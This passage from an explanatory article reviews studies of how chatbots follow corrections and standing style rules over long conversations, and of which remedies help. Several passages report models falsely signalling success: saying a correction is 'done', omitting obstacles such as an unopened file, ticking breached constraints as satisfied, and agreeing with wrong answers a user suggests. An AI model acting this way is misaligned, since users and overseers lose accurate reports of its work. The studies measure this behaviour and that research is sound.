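Chen and colleagues also put the tasks into single messages, with and without the proposed change. The averages across the eight models were:

| What the user says | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
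| The original task, with no change raised | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| The original task, with two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| The new value from the start | 90.9% | not tested |
| A proposed change, then acceptance | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| A proposed change, then rejection | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several turns did the most damage, lowering scores by 36 points. Proposing a change and then rejecting it lowered them by another 8 points, even though the task was unchanged. An accepted change lowered them by about 5.5 points.

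The clarifying questions alone caused a drop of 4.4 points, so some of that loss is unrelated to the rejected value. They added two messages and two more replies from the model, but no competing number. The dialogues with a rejected change were 3.6 points worse than the clarified ones, which is a fairer estimate of the rejected value's own effect. For accepted changes the difference was only 1.1 points, small enough to be chance.

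### Mention without a conversation

The single-message versions are the best evidence that merely mentioning a value can interfere, because they rule out two other explanations for the errors after an accepted or rejected change.

The revised tasks were about as hard as the originals. The models scored 90.9% when the message gave the new value from the start, such as two bags instead of four, and 91.7% with the original value. Harder sums therefore don't seem to explain why accuracy fell after an accepted change.

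The message states the complete problem with four bags, adds a last-minute thought about two bags, and tells the model to ignore it. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. The other explanation, that the model lost the correction somewhere in the conversation or relied on one of its own earlier replies, can't account for this drop. A single message has no earlier replies, and this one is too short for the model to lose the rejection, which comes within a few words of the suggestion. The extra words didn't change the task, so their presence in the text must have caused the interference.

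The result for accepted changes in a single message is harder to interpret. In that message, the problem with four bags is followed by a statement that the chef "bought 2 bags of onions" and then by agreement to it. A reader could reasonably take that as two more bags, making six. Some of the 5.7-point loss may therefore come from ambiguous wording, which is much less of a problem when the message contains an instruction to ignore the revision.

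The averages also combine very different models. With each model's results combined across task types, a rejected suggestion in a single message lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by about 20 points. The drop was 6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and only 2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Over several turns, all eight models scored lower after a rejection than in the uninterrupted dialogue, by between 2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 19 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6-Luna dropped 9 points and Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 3. So the interference is much weaker in some current models, but it still affects others.

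### The rejected value in the wrong answers

If rejected material causes errors, it should appear in the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved when uninterrupted but failed when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Across ten models (the eight in the main results and two smaller ones), 446 of these 748 new errors (59.6%) contained the rejected content. After an accepted change, 201 of 649 new errors (31.0%) contained the value the user had replaced.

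In one of these errors, Jairus earns $0.80 for each task and Jenny earns $0.50, and both complete 20. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and gave the difference in their earnings as $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a problem about a $2,400 pay cheque. The user raised a car payment from 20% of the cheque to 21% and authorised the change, but the model kept 20% and reported $720 left over instead of $696.

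The 59.6% probably overstates how often the model used the rejected value. The software searched the whole final reply, including explanations and code comments, so it would also count a reply that mentioned the rejected value correctly but failed for another reason. Chen and colleagues don't say how often correct replies mention the rejected value. They describe the pattern as consistent with models treating what someone has mentioned as still in effect, and the count supports little more than that. The single-message comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting the errors.

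Repeated rejections do more harm than a single one. On 372 of the tasks, the user proposed and rejected up to four different values for the same requirement. Four small or medium-sized models started at 47.6% and fell to 32.2% after one rejection, 27.1% after two and 26.8% after four. Most of the drop came from the first rejected value. Four rounds of clarifying questions brought the models down only to 39.5%.

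More discussion after the decision didn't help either. In these dialogues, four rounds of clarifying questions lowered the accuracy of the same models' final answers by another 2.7 points after a rejection and 3.5 points after an acceptance.

### From arithmetic to articles

Intent-Eval contains no articles, so applying its results to them is an inference, and its error rates certainly don't carry over. One wrong number makes an arithmetic answer wrong, while an article can contain a rejected reference and still be sound everywhere else. However, an article has far more places where a rejected fact can reappear, and no software marks the error.

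The interference itself is more likely to carry over. If a number can still influence a simple sum after a short, explicit rejection, a false study that has filled two sentences of a draft could plausibly keep influencing the draft too.

The test's design may also have lowered the scores over several turns. On the database tasks, five quite different models all scored between 42% and 43% in the uninterrupted dialogue, although each had solved more than 92% of them in a single message. Such similar scores suggest that the set-up limited how well any model could do. The 36-point loss from splitting a task could therefore overestimate the loss in ordinary chats. The comparisons between matched dialogues are more reliable, because any effect of the set-up is common to all four versions.

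Another experiment found that models usually follow a plain correction. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user adds a detail, replaces one (such as New York with Brooklyn) or switches to a related task. When the user's only changes were two replaced values, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell only from 99% to 97%. In a separate check, GPT-5.1 stated at the end of each turn what the user currently wanted, and it was right 96% of the time after two replacements.

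This effect is much smaller than in Intent-Eval, where an accepted change lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score by almost 13 points on arithmetic problems from the same collection. The two studies differ in their models, number of messages and wording. Tack and colleagues' simulated user states the new value directly. In Intent-Eval, the user suggests the new value in a question, and the message that accepts or rejects it never repeats the value, so the model has to work out what "that revision" refers to. An explicit correction is probably easier to follow than a suggestion followed by a verdict, though neither team compared the two wordings directly.

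Corrections became less reliable when the conversation also contained other changes. With two new details, two replacements and two switches of task, GPT-5.5's score fell to 80.5%. The switches lowered it most, to 87.5% on their own. The models also did worse when new details or replacements followed a switch than when the conversation ended there. In those longer conversations, they had to combine what the user had said before the switch with what came later.

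Writing sessions involve many such switches. A user might correct a reference, then ask for a shorter version, a headline and a summary for social media. The chatbot should apply the correction to each new task, but the false study in the hospital example could return at any of these switches.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem when it introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said earlier models sometimes mistook a message meant to steer the work for a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. The company says Astra can take in new requirements without dropping the broader task. If so, the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna overstate the problem in the newest models.

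A model can fail to follow a request even when the request is restated in full. Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on database queries and restated the complete current request at every turn. Its accuracy improved but stayed below the 80% it reached with a single message. Losing track of the request therefore explained only part of the drop in accuracy, and the rest presumably came from the older material still in the conversation.

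### Too stubborn or too agreeable

Users who correct an article are often less sure of the right answer than the users described so far. They suspect that a reference is false, or remember a different date, and ask the model about it. The reply then depends heavily on which model they use.

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 mathematical questions that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't, usually because information was missing. They then challenged every reply in three separate ways. One challenge was just "Are you sure?" Another repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was correct. The third asked whether the answer shouldn't be 36, which was never correct.

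When challenged, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their correct answers to the solvable questions, but they also repeated most of their wrong answers and corrected only about 5% to 10% of them. GPT-4o repeated its wrong answer in more than 70% of cases, however the challenge was worded.

A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite fault. When challenged, it corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable questions but kept only 57% to 69% of its correct ones. Its first answers had been right 95% of the time, so it lost far more correct answers than it gained, and its average accuracy on these questions fell to 37%.

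Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable questions. It corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong answers and replaced another 20% to 29% with new wrong ones, though these percentages are rough because it had made only about 50 errors on these questions. It was weaker on the 2,600 questions that had no answer. When the user suggested 36, it gave that answer to 1,127 of them (43%). GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion than after the other two challenges.

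The questions without an answer resemble a request for a source that doesn't exist. In both cases, the right response is to say that none exists. If a writer asks whether a claim should cite some half-remembered paper instead, a model may agree only because the writer suggested it. If that paper doesn't exist either, the correction has replaced one hallucinated citation with another.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the challenges gave them no evidence. Telling a chatbot that a study is missing from the journal's table of contents gives it more information than asking "Are you sure?" Lachenmaier and colleagues expect similar patterns outside mathematics but haven't tested them. Their results still show why a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. DeepSeek changed many answers, right or wrong, because somebody had questioned them.

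A vague complaint also doesn't show where the mistake was made. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) illustrates this with a flight booking. The user doesn't want to leave before 6 pm, but the assistant reverses the limit and looks only for flights before 6 pm. When the user turns one down, the refusal shows that this flight is unsuitable but not which earlier step went wrong, so the assistant may change the airline and keep the mistaken time. Similarly, if a writer says only that a paragraph is wrong, a model may reword the finding about earplugs when the fault lies in the source.

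### Why "done" proves little

A chatbot may say it has corrected an error when it hasn't. It often says this, along with an apology, before it generates the revised text, so the statement is only a prediction. If the statement comes after the revised text, the model can compare that text with the old version, but nothing forces it to.

An apology is also a normal response to any complaint, and that makes it uninformative. In a made-up example, suppose that 80% of corrections succeed. The model apologises and says "done" in 95% of the successful cases and in 90% of the failed ones. For a user who sees such a reply, the probability that the correction succeeded is

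$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.90} \approx 0.81$$

The model's assurance that the correction is "done" has raised the probability that it worked by about one percentage point. The assurance would be useful only if models said "done" much less often after failed corrections than after successful ones, and no published experiment has measured this for articles.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that newer models can still fail to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions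 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, substantially reduce these omissions.

Failing to mention an obstacle is different from falsely claiming success, but the two may look the same to the user. Suppose a writer uploads a study and asks the model to correct a quotation against it, but the file doesn't open. If the model replies with a smooth new quotation and doesn't mention the file, the reply looks just like a successful correction. Amanda Guinzburg had the same problem when ChatGPT commented fluently on essays it hadn't read.

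Early testers also complained that the GPT-6.2 models declared tasks complete too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The complaints don't give a rate, and the company's two tests didn't involve articles, so we can't tell from them how often a current chatbot wrongly says it has finished a correction.

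The revised text is the only direct evidence that the model made the change. Asking the model to confirm it is only a little better than trusting its first note, because the question is itself a challenge. Some models may respond by repeating that the reference is gone even if it is still there, while others may apologise and alter a passage that was already right.

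## Why standing instructions on style and format fade

A writer opens a chat with three rules: no em dashes, plain sentences and British spelling. The first draft follows them. Ten replies later, the dashes are back, the sentences are ornate and "colour" is spelled "color", though nobody withdrew the rules. When a user corrects a fact, the transcript contains two competing statements, the original error and the correction. A style rule has no competing statement, but the chatbot has to follow it in every later reply.

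Standing instructions may fade because they drop out of the model's context, because its attention is spread over more text, because it returns to the style it learned in training, or because a later request, such as "make it livelier", conflicts with them. Several of these can happen in the same chat, and most experiments can rule out only one or two.

### How far adherence falls

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well chatbots keep following instructions in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They collected rules that real users had given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and discarded those that models tend to follow without being told. In each conversation, an invented person asked everyday questions, and a separate model judged whether each reply obeyed every rule in force. They tested eleven models, ten with downloadable weights.

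When the user gave one rule in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at once, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The 63% figure may overstate the fading, because the final reply had to obey three rules and the first reply only one. Even without fading, a model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, would follow all three only 73% of the time. But once three rules were in force, accuracy was also lower in conversations where the user had added them one at a time than in those where the user had given all three at the start.

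The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had its score fall by up to 12% with a single rule, but 25% with three at once and 40% when rules accumulated. The judging model wrongly failed about 12% of replies that other models had written to obey a rule. These errors lower all the scores but don't explain why they decline, since the judge saw each reply separately.

Adding rules makes a model less likely to follow all of them, even without a long chat. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on a short essay with 10 to 160 rules at once, including an exact range for the word count and a ban on exclamation marks. The share of essays that obeyed every rule fell as the number of rules rose. Much of this drop would be expected even if the success rate for each rule stayed the same. At 98% success per rule, a model would obey all of 10 rules 82% of the time and all of 40 rules 45% of the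 time. So some of what looks like fading in a long session may happen because the writer keeps adding rules.

### When the rules leave the context window

If the software drops the oldest turns to make room, it drops the rules first, because the writer stated them at the start. Suppose somebody drafts an article in 600-word sections, so that each turn takes about 900 tokens. A 16,000-token window fills after about 17 turns, and the model soon stops receiving the rules. Uploading a 30-page report at the start would take up about 12,000 tokens and leave room for only four turns. With a 128,000-token window and no uploads, the rules would last for about 140 turns.

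Once the rules are gone, little keeps the model from using em dashes as often as it would in a new chat. It may still use fewer for a while because its recent replies did, and models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text.

When a summary replaces earlier parts of a conversation, the loss of instructions can be less obvious. Anthropic's default instruction for summaries doesn't specifically mention corrections or style. A summary that reads "the user wants clear British English" keeps the spelling rule, makes the request for plain sentences vaguer and omits the rule about em dashes. It also replaces the earlier drafts, which had served as examples of the right style. If the chatbot stops following one rule but still follows another, the writer has some reason to suspect a summary, although a strong habit from training could produce the same pattern.

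Context loss probably explains little of the decline that Canaverde and colleagues measured, because their software cut the oldest text only when a conversation exceeded the model's context window. With a window of 128,000 tokens, a common size, a 50-turn conversation would lose nothing unless its turns averaged more than about 1,900 words. Models also broke their instructions in other experiments where the whole conversation filled only a small part of the window, so context loss could not have been the cause there.

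### A shrinking share of attention

Rules that stay in the window can still lose influence. The writer's three rules take up about 12 tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly over all the text, their share after $t$ more tokens would be

$$\frac{12}{12+t}$$

which is about 1% after 1,200 tokens, or one 900-word draft, and about 0.1% after 12,000.

The best-known evidence, now old, comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might have to reply only in French and the other to sound joyful. Each round, the researchers asked one of them a test question and used software to check whether the answer followed its instruction. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B had drifted significantly from its instruction.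 It had also begun to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the conversation.

That second result matters for drafting because the model writes most of the text that accumulates in the conversation. If a few em dashes slip into one reply, they are in the context as examples for the next.

Li and colleagues also measured how much attention a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to its system prompt. The share stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas the formula above predicts a smooth decline. The published measurements come from 12 conversations and one of the model's many attention calculations, and they show only that attention to the prompt and compliance with it declined together. Li and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis.

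More recent work makes the link more plausible and the arithmetic less simple. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by exactly the same human-written text, then measured how far the models' internal states still differed. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompt. In trained models the difference shrank roughly in proportion to

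$$t^{-\alpha}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

If attention were spread evenly and nothing else were at work, $\alpha$ would be 1, and ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the difference. At the measured rates, it leaves between 20% and 28%, so the prompt fades more slowly than even attention would predict. Xiang also found that attention weights alone are a misleading guide, because some tokens receive a lot of weight without passing on much information. When Xiang raised the attention that a model gave to its instruction, the model followed it better, which is the closest thing here to causal evidence.

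These measurements were mostly made on small research models over about 2,000 tokens of text, and a difference in internal states isn't the same as a difference in how well a model follows instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example closer to a writer's experience. A user asks for every reply to start with the letter r and stay under 200 words. An ordinary chatbot starts its first reply correctly, but misses the letter by the fourth turn and again in the tenth. The instruction is still in the input, followed by thousands of tokens of earlier replies. This is a single conversation, chosen as an illustration.

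One result from Canaverde and colleagues doesn't fit the even-attention formula. In some conversations, the user replaced the old rule with a new one every ten turns. At turn 41 the new rule was a few words in a very long transcript, so even attention would have given it a tiny share from the start. Yet the models followed it about as well as the first rule at turn 1. They evidently give the newest message extra weight, so the length of the chat matters less than how long ago the user stated the rule. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the many earlier replies written under other rules competed with the new one.

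### The pull of trained habits

When an instruction's influence weakens, the model stops following it and likely does whatever it would have done without it.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 100 scripts, each containing 100 user messages on entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every script once with no special instructions, once with a system prompt to be sarcastic and impatient, and once with a system prompt to be cold and machine-like. A judging model scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on qualities such as inappropriate communication and empathic language.

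All three models were convincing at first in both the sarcastic and the cold manner. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini softened, dropping about three points (half the length of the scale) on inappropriate communication. Gemini's dropped only 0.15. The cold versions of all three grew warmer, gaining 0.5 to 0.8 points on empathic language.

Reani and colleagues also ran the same scripts without a persona, so they could compare each reply with the model's default reply at the same point. Averaged over three measures, DeepSeek with the sarcastic persona began 2.8 points away from its default and ended 1.2 points away. The models with cold personas also moved towards their defaults, though less far, and random drift would not have brought all of them closer.

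The sarcastic models also moved further towards their defaults in finance, medicine and mental health (1.55 points on average) than in entertainment (0.67). If they had drifted only because the instruction became a smaller share of the text, the topic shouldn't have mattered much, unless the replies differed greatly in length. Companies presumably train their models to be especially careful and kind with people who ask about an illness, and that training seems to have had a stronger effect on those topics.

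The experiment has weaknesses. The software trimmed long conversations with a sliding window, so context loss may have contributed. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, one of the models under test, and for each reply it was given human-rated examples from the same stage of a conversation. If the late examples were milder, they could have lowered the late scores. But the scores for Gemini's sarcastic replies hardly changed under the same procedure, so this can't account for most of the drop.

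Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tell a friend about their school day. The portrayals grew less faithful over 28 messages, and reminders reduced the drift but did not end it. Leins and colleagues left out students with few symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift for them. That earlier result would be expected if models return to a default, since such characters are already close to the model's normal manner.

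A writer's instructions should last longest when they ask for something the model already tends to do. An instruction to write plain sentences, for example, may fade quickly if the model usually writes elaborate ones.

### The em dash

The em dash is a useful test of standing instructions because software can count it. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. Custom instructions are text that a user saves in the settings for use in every chat. OpenAI claimed less in its own post, calling ChatGPT "better at not using em dashes", as quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*.

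The announcement followed the release of GPT-5.1. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that the default hadn't changed, and that some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using dashes after being told not to. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained one.

A few months later, Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted the dashes in essays of about 1,000 words that four models wrote on ten everyday topics. The models wrote under three conditions: no style rules, a ban on formatting such as headings and bullet points, and that ban with an additional instruction not to use em dashes.

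| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules on style | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Formatting banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Formatting and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays that Freeburg counted for comparison. The ban was in the same short message as the request, so neither context loss nor a long transcript can explain this. In 5,000-word essays, its rate under the ban rose to 6.97. The rate without a ban also rose, and Freeburg attributes the increase to the extra transitions in longer pieces, though the instruction may have weakened as the essay grew.

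Chatbots' em dash habit probably comes from their training. Freeburg argues that models pick it up from web text full of Markdown, a simple code for headings and lists in which dashes mark boundaries, and that later training amplifies or removes it. The claim about later training has better support. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words before its final training and none afterwards, and OpenAI's rate fell from 11.51 with GPT-4.1 to 0.75 with GPT-5.4. The Markdown explanation is harder to test, and Freeburg mentions a rival theory that models learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books.

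The newer models can therefore obey the rule completely in a single essay. Altman's statement and Freeburg's counts don't show whether the models still obey it in the twentieth reply of a chat, after the writer has asked for a livelier opening and pasted in three paragraphs full of dashes.

### Later requests that pull the other way

Most writers don't just repeat "continue". They also ask for more detail, more energy or a stronger argument, and each request can conflict with an earlier rule. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) built a test called DriftBench to study this with research proposals.

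It consists of 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief has five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit, and several banned moves. Seven models wrote proposals in four settings. In the first, they wrote a single reply. In the second, the user said only "Continue." over six turns. In the third, the user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". The fourth added pauses to reflect on the brief. The analysis covers 2,116 runs.

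After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints. The last of these restatements was 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the shortfall came from one model whose answers had hit a length limit. Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. The constraints were still in the conversation and the models could repeat them, so missing text can't explain the violations. A chatbot that repeats a rule correctly may still break it in the next draft.

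Kruthof counted a run as a breach if the model restated the constraints correctly but its final proposal stretched or violated at least one of them. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the same proposals. The first two columns of figures show the share of runs in breach when the user applied pressure. The last column shows the share of individual constraints that Claude found stretched or violated when it checked them one by one.

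| Model | Breaches, Claude as judge | Breaches, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not met, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

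The two judges disagree so much because most scores fell close to the cutoff for a breach. They scored adherence from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a breach. About 85% of the scores under pressure were either 3 or 4. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on average, which was enough to change many of them from "kept" to "broken".

The judges agree far better on the effect of pressure than on the level of adherence. Between the single reply and the final reply under pressure, average adherence fell by about a third of a point with both judges, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Claude and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. Adherence was also about a third of a point lower under pressure than after six turns of "Continue.", and this difference remained after adjusting for length, so what the user asked for mattered as well as the number of turns.

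Some proposals broke a constraint before any pressure, so the breach rates don't measure only the damage done by later requests. Claude judged that Flash-Lite had already broken a constraint in 42% of runs after its first turn. The rates also depend on the method of judging. Claude marked 75% of Sonnet's runs as breaches when it scored each proposal as a whole. But when it scored the constraints separately, 6.2% failed, and because no brief had more than eight constraints, at most half of the runs can have contained a failure.

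Most breaches seem to have been slight, though a substantial minority were worse. Claude gave 91% of the runs it counted as breaches a score of 3, meaning that the proposal had stretched a constraint. Such a proposal might run a little over its budget, while an outright violation would ignore the budget. But these scores too depend on the judge. When Kruthof told the judge to be sceptical, 87% of the breaches scored below 3. Human raters, who checked a smaller set, found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single replies and 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure. Of the 486 constraints that both people and the model judge checked, people marked 27 as violated and the model marked none.

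The models were poor at noticing this. They had to finish with a checklist of the constraints, and Kruthof compared the checklists from five of the seven models with the judge's verdicts. The checklists contained 229 entries for constraints that the judge considered stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and none as broken.

These results come from proposals, not articles, and a budget is a different kind of rule from a ban on em dashes. Encouragingly for writers, the models broke only 2.5% of prohibitions, compared with 19.8% of resource limits, although these figures depend on how another model sorted the constraints into types. Models may therefore be more likely to break a word limit than a punctuation ban, since adding an example makes it harder to stay under 800 words but doesn't require an em dash.

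It's also debatable whether every breach is a failure. Somebody who asks for plain sentences and later for "something with more flair" may want the plain sentences to give way. Kruthof acknowledges that part of the effect may be reasonable adaptation to the latest request. But given identical requests, some models kept nearly all the constraints while others often didn't, so the requests alone didn't make the breaches unavoidable. A model could also point out the conflict and ask which instruction to follow. The models openly renegotiated the constraint in two of the 282 cases where the judge found one stretched or violated.

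### Steady decay or a plateau

The 50-turn conversations show steady decline, but shorter experiments suggest that the drift can level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked models to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit. The user made a conflicting request in each later turn, first for a more conversational version, then for a personal anecdote, and so on for eight turns.

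They measured drift as the distance between a model's probabilities for the next token and those of their standard, a stronger model called GPT-4.1. A distance of zero would mean the probabilities were identical. For two Llama models, the distance varied from turn to turn around a fixed level and didn't keep growing. Simulated customer-service conversations gave a similar result. Reminding the models of their goal usually lowered the level.

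The data support a plateau better than they support a force that maintains it. Dongre and colleagues describe the plateau as a balance, in which something pulls a model back when it has drifted too far. Their evidence is that large distances tended to be followed by smaller ones. Chance alone produces the same pattern, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more ordinary one. On their scale, random scatter around a fixed level would give a slope of about −1, and three of the six slopes they report are within 0.05 of that.

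A model can also plateau while still breaking an instruction. In one example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 words on the second turn and 160 on the third. A model that kept exceeding the limit by the same amount would count as stable.

DriftBench reports a similar pattern for one model, Flash-Lite. Under pressure, the share of its proposals that broke a constraint rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. Flash-Lite's jump came with the first request for a change and didn't appear when the user just said "Continue", which suggests that the conflict between instructions caused it.

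In both the steady and the level pictures, much of the loss comes early. Diluted attention would produce that pattern too. If every turn is equally long, an instruction's share of the text halves between the first turn and the second, but falls by only an eighth between the seventh and the eighth. Over eight turns, the later part of the curve is hard to tell from a flat line, but over 50 turns the slow decline would still show.

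The two studies differ on whether the decline ever stops, and their experiments are too different to settle the question. Canaverde and colleagues counted broken rules over 50 turns, mostly without conflicting requests. Dongre and colleagues tested small or older models over eight turns of growing conflict, measuring how far each differed from another model. An afternoon of writing with a chatbot involves both a long conversation, as in the first study, and conflicting requests, as in the second.

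## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

Researchers who measured these failures often tested a fix in the same study, and a few teams have built systems to fix them. Most of the fixes help, but each addresses a particular cause and tends not to affect the others. Most of the tests used puzzles, personas or technical documents. The test material most like an article was a research report with citations.

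### Editing the reply instead of describing the error

A user who objects to a false study adds another mention of it to the transcript. Editing the model's earlier reply would instead remove the study from that reply. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *In-Place Feedback*. The user overwrites the mistaken sentence and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there.

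Choi and colleagues compared direct edits with ordinary feedback messages on hard mathematics and science questions, over ten turns. In both conditions, GPT-5-mini simulated the user. It had the right solution, found the earliest serious mistake and supplied the correction, either as a message or as a replacement sentence. The three models tested were small, with four to eight billion parameters.

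Direct edits gave higher accuracy than messages for every model on every set of questions. On one set, all three models were more accurate by the fifth turn with edits than by the last turn with messages. Edits also used 79.1% fewer tokens, because the transcript didn't keep growing and the models didn't rewrite the parts that were already right.

A further test helps to explain the difference. It used logic puzzles, so software could check every cell of the grid after each turn. With ordinary messages, the models at first accepted most corrections but spoiled some cells that had been right. Later they preserved more of the grid, but the share of corrections they accepted fell between the fifth and ninth turns. With direct edits, they accepted more corrections in the late turns and fixed more errors that nobody had pointed out.

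The 2026 conference version of *In-Place Feedback* presents the method as a way for experts to work on drafts that contain "subtle factual or logical errors". In the mathematics tests, software deleted everything after the corrected sentence, since any later step might depend on it. If software did the same to an article, a correction in the second paragraph would delete all the later paragraphs, including references that the writer had already checked.

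The puzzle test is a better guide for prose because it removed only the steps that relied on the mistake, though somebody still has to find those steps. In the hospital example, the user would delete both the Halvorsen sentence and the one about "a gain of that size". The paragraph would then be correct, and the model would have nothing left to fix. ChatGPT's writing blocks allow roughly this, since later replies can use the edited text, but any earlier complaint about Halvorsen stays in the chat.

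*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets users edit the model's written-out reasoning. It aims to avoid a familiar exchange in which the user points out a faulty step, the model acknowledges the mistake, and its next answer repeats it. The software compares the edited reasoning with the original, highlights the user's changes and removes most of what came after them. A second model can then condense the result before the main model tries the question again. On science and mathematics problems, this method improved the success rate of corrections by more than 25% over correction by dialogue and used about 40% fewer tokens.

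In preliminary experiments, editing alone was sometimes not enough, because the corrected input could be so similar to the old one that the model repeated the old wrong ending. Zhou and colleagues therefore also mask numbers and reword the text. Masking may suit a physics problem in which the model recalculates every value, but it would remove the key finding from a paragraph reporting that two researchers measured 52 decibels in 14 wards.

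### Reminders, recaps and stored corrections

An instruction can lose influence while it is still in the context window, so the obvious remedy is to repeat it. How much this helps depends on the reminder's content.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, in which models played students with ADHD. At certain points, software inserted a message that applied only to the model's next reply.

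| Inserted message | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A fixed two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona description | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

For the first two kinds, a fixed schedule worked about as well as waiting until software detected drift. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings of 18 symptoms with those from the start of the conversation, then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of.

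The 87% is probably too high, because the same four judging models, using the same 18 items, produced both the ratings behind each instruction and the final scores. The instruction therefore gave the model the exact criteria it would be scored on. Leins and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

No reminder stopped the drift entirely, but a specific complaint plausibly works better than a general one. "Your last reply had four em dashes and I asked for none" gives a model more information than "remember my style rules".

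In DriftBench, where users pressed models to change research proposals, Kruthof tested a longer kind of reminder. After the second and fourth turns, the models completed a structured reflection on the brief, and then the same pressure resumed. The reflections lowered the breach rate for some models but not for others, and the proposals still became more complicated than the brief required.

The average scores make the recaps look useless. Adherence to the constraints was 3.46 out of 4 with recaps and 3.45 without. But the two averages come from different judges. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the proposals written without recaps, while GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals written with them. GPT-5.4 had rated Sonnet's other proposals 0.81 points lower than Opus did, and Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the total. On Opus's scale, the average with recaps would therefore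 be roughly

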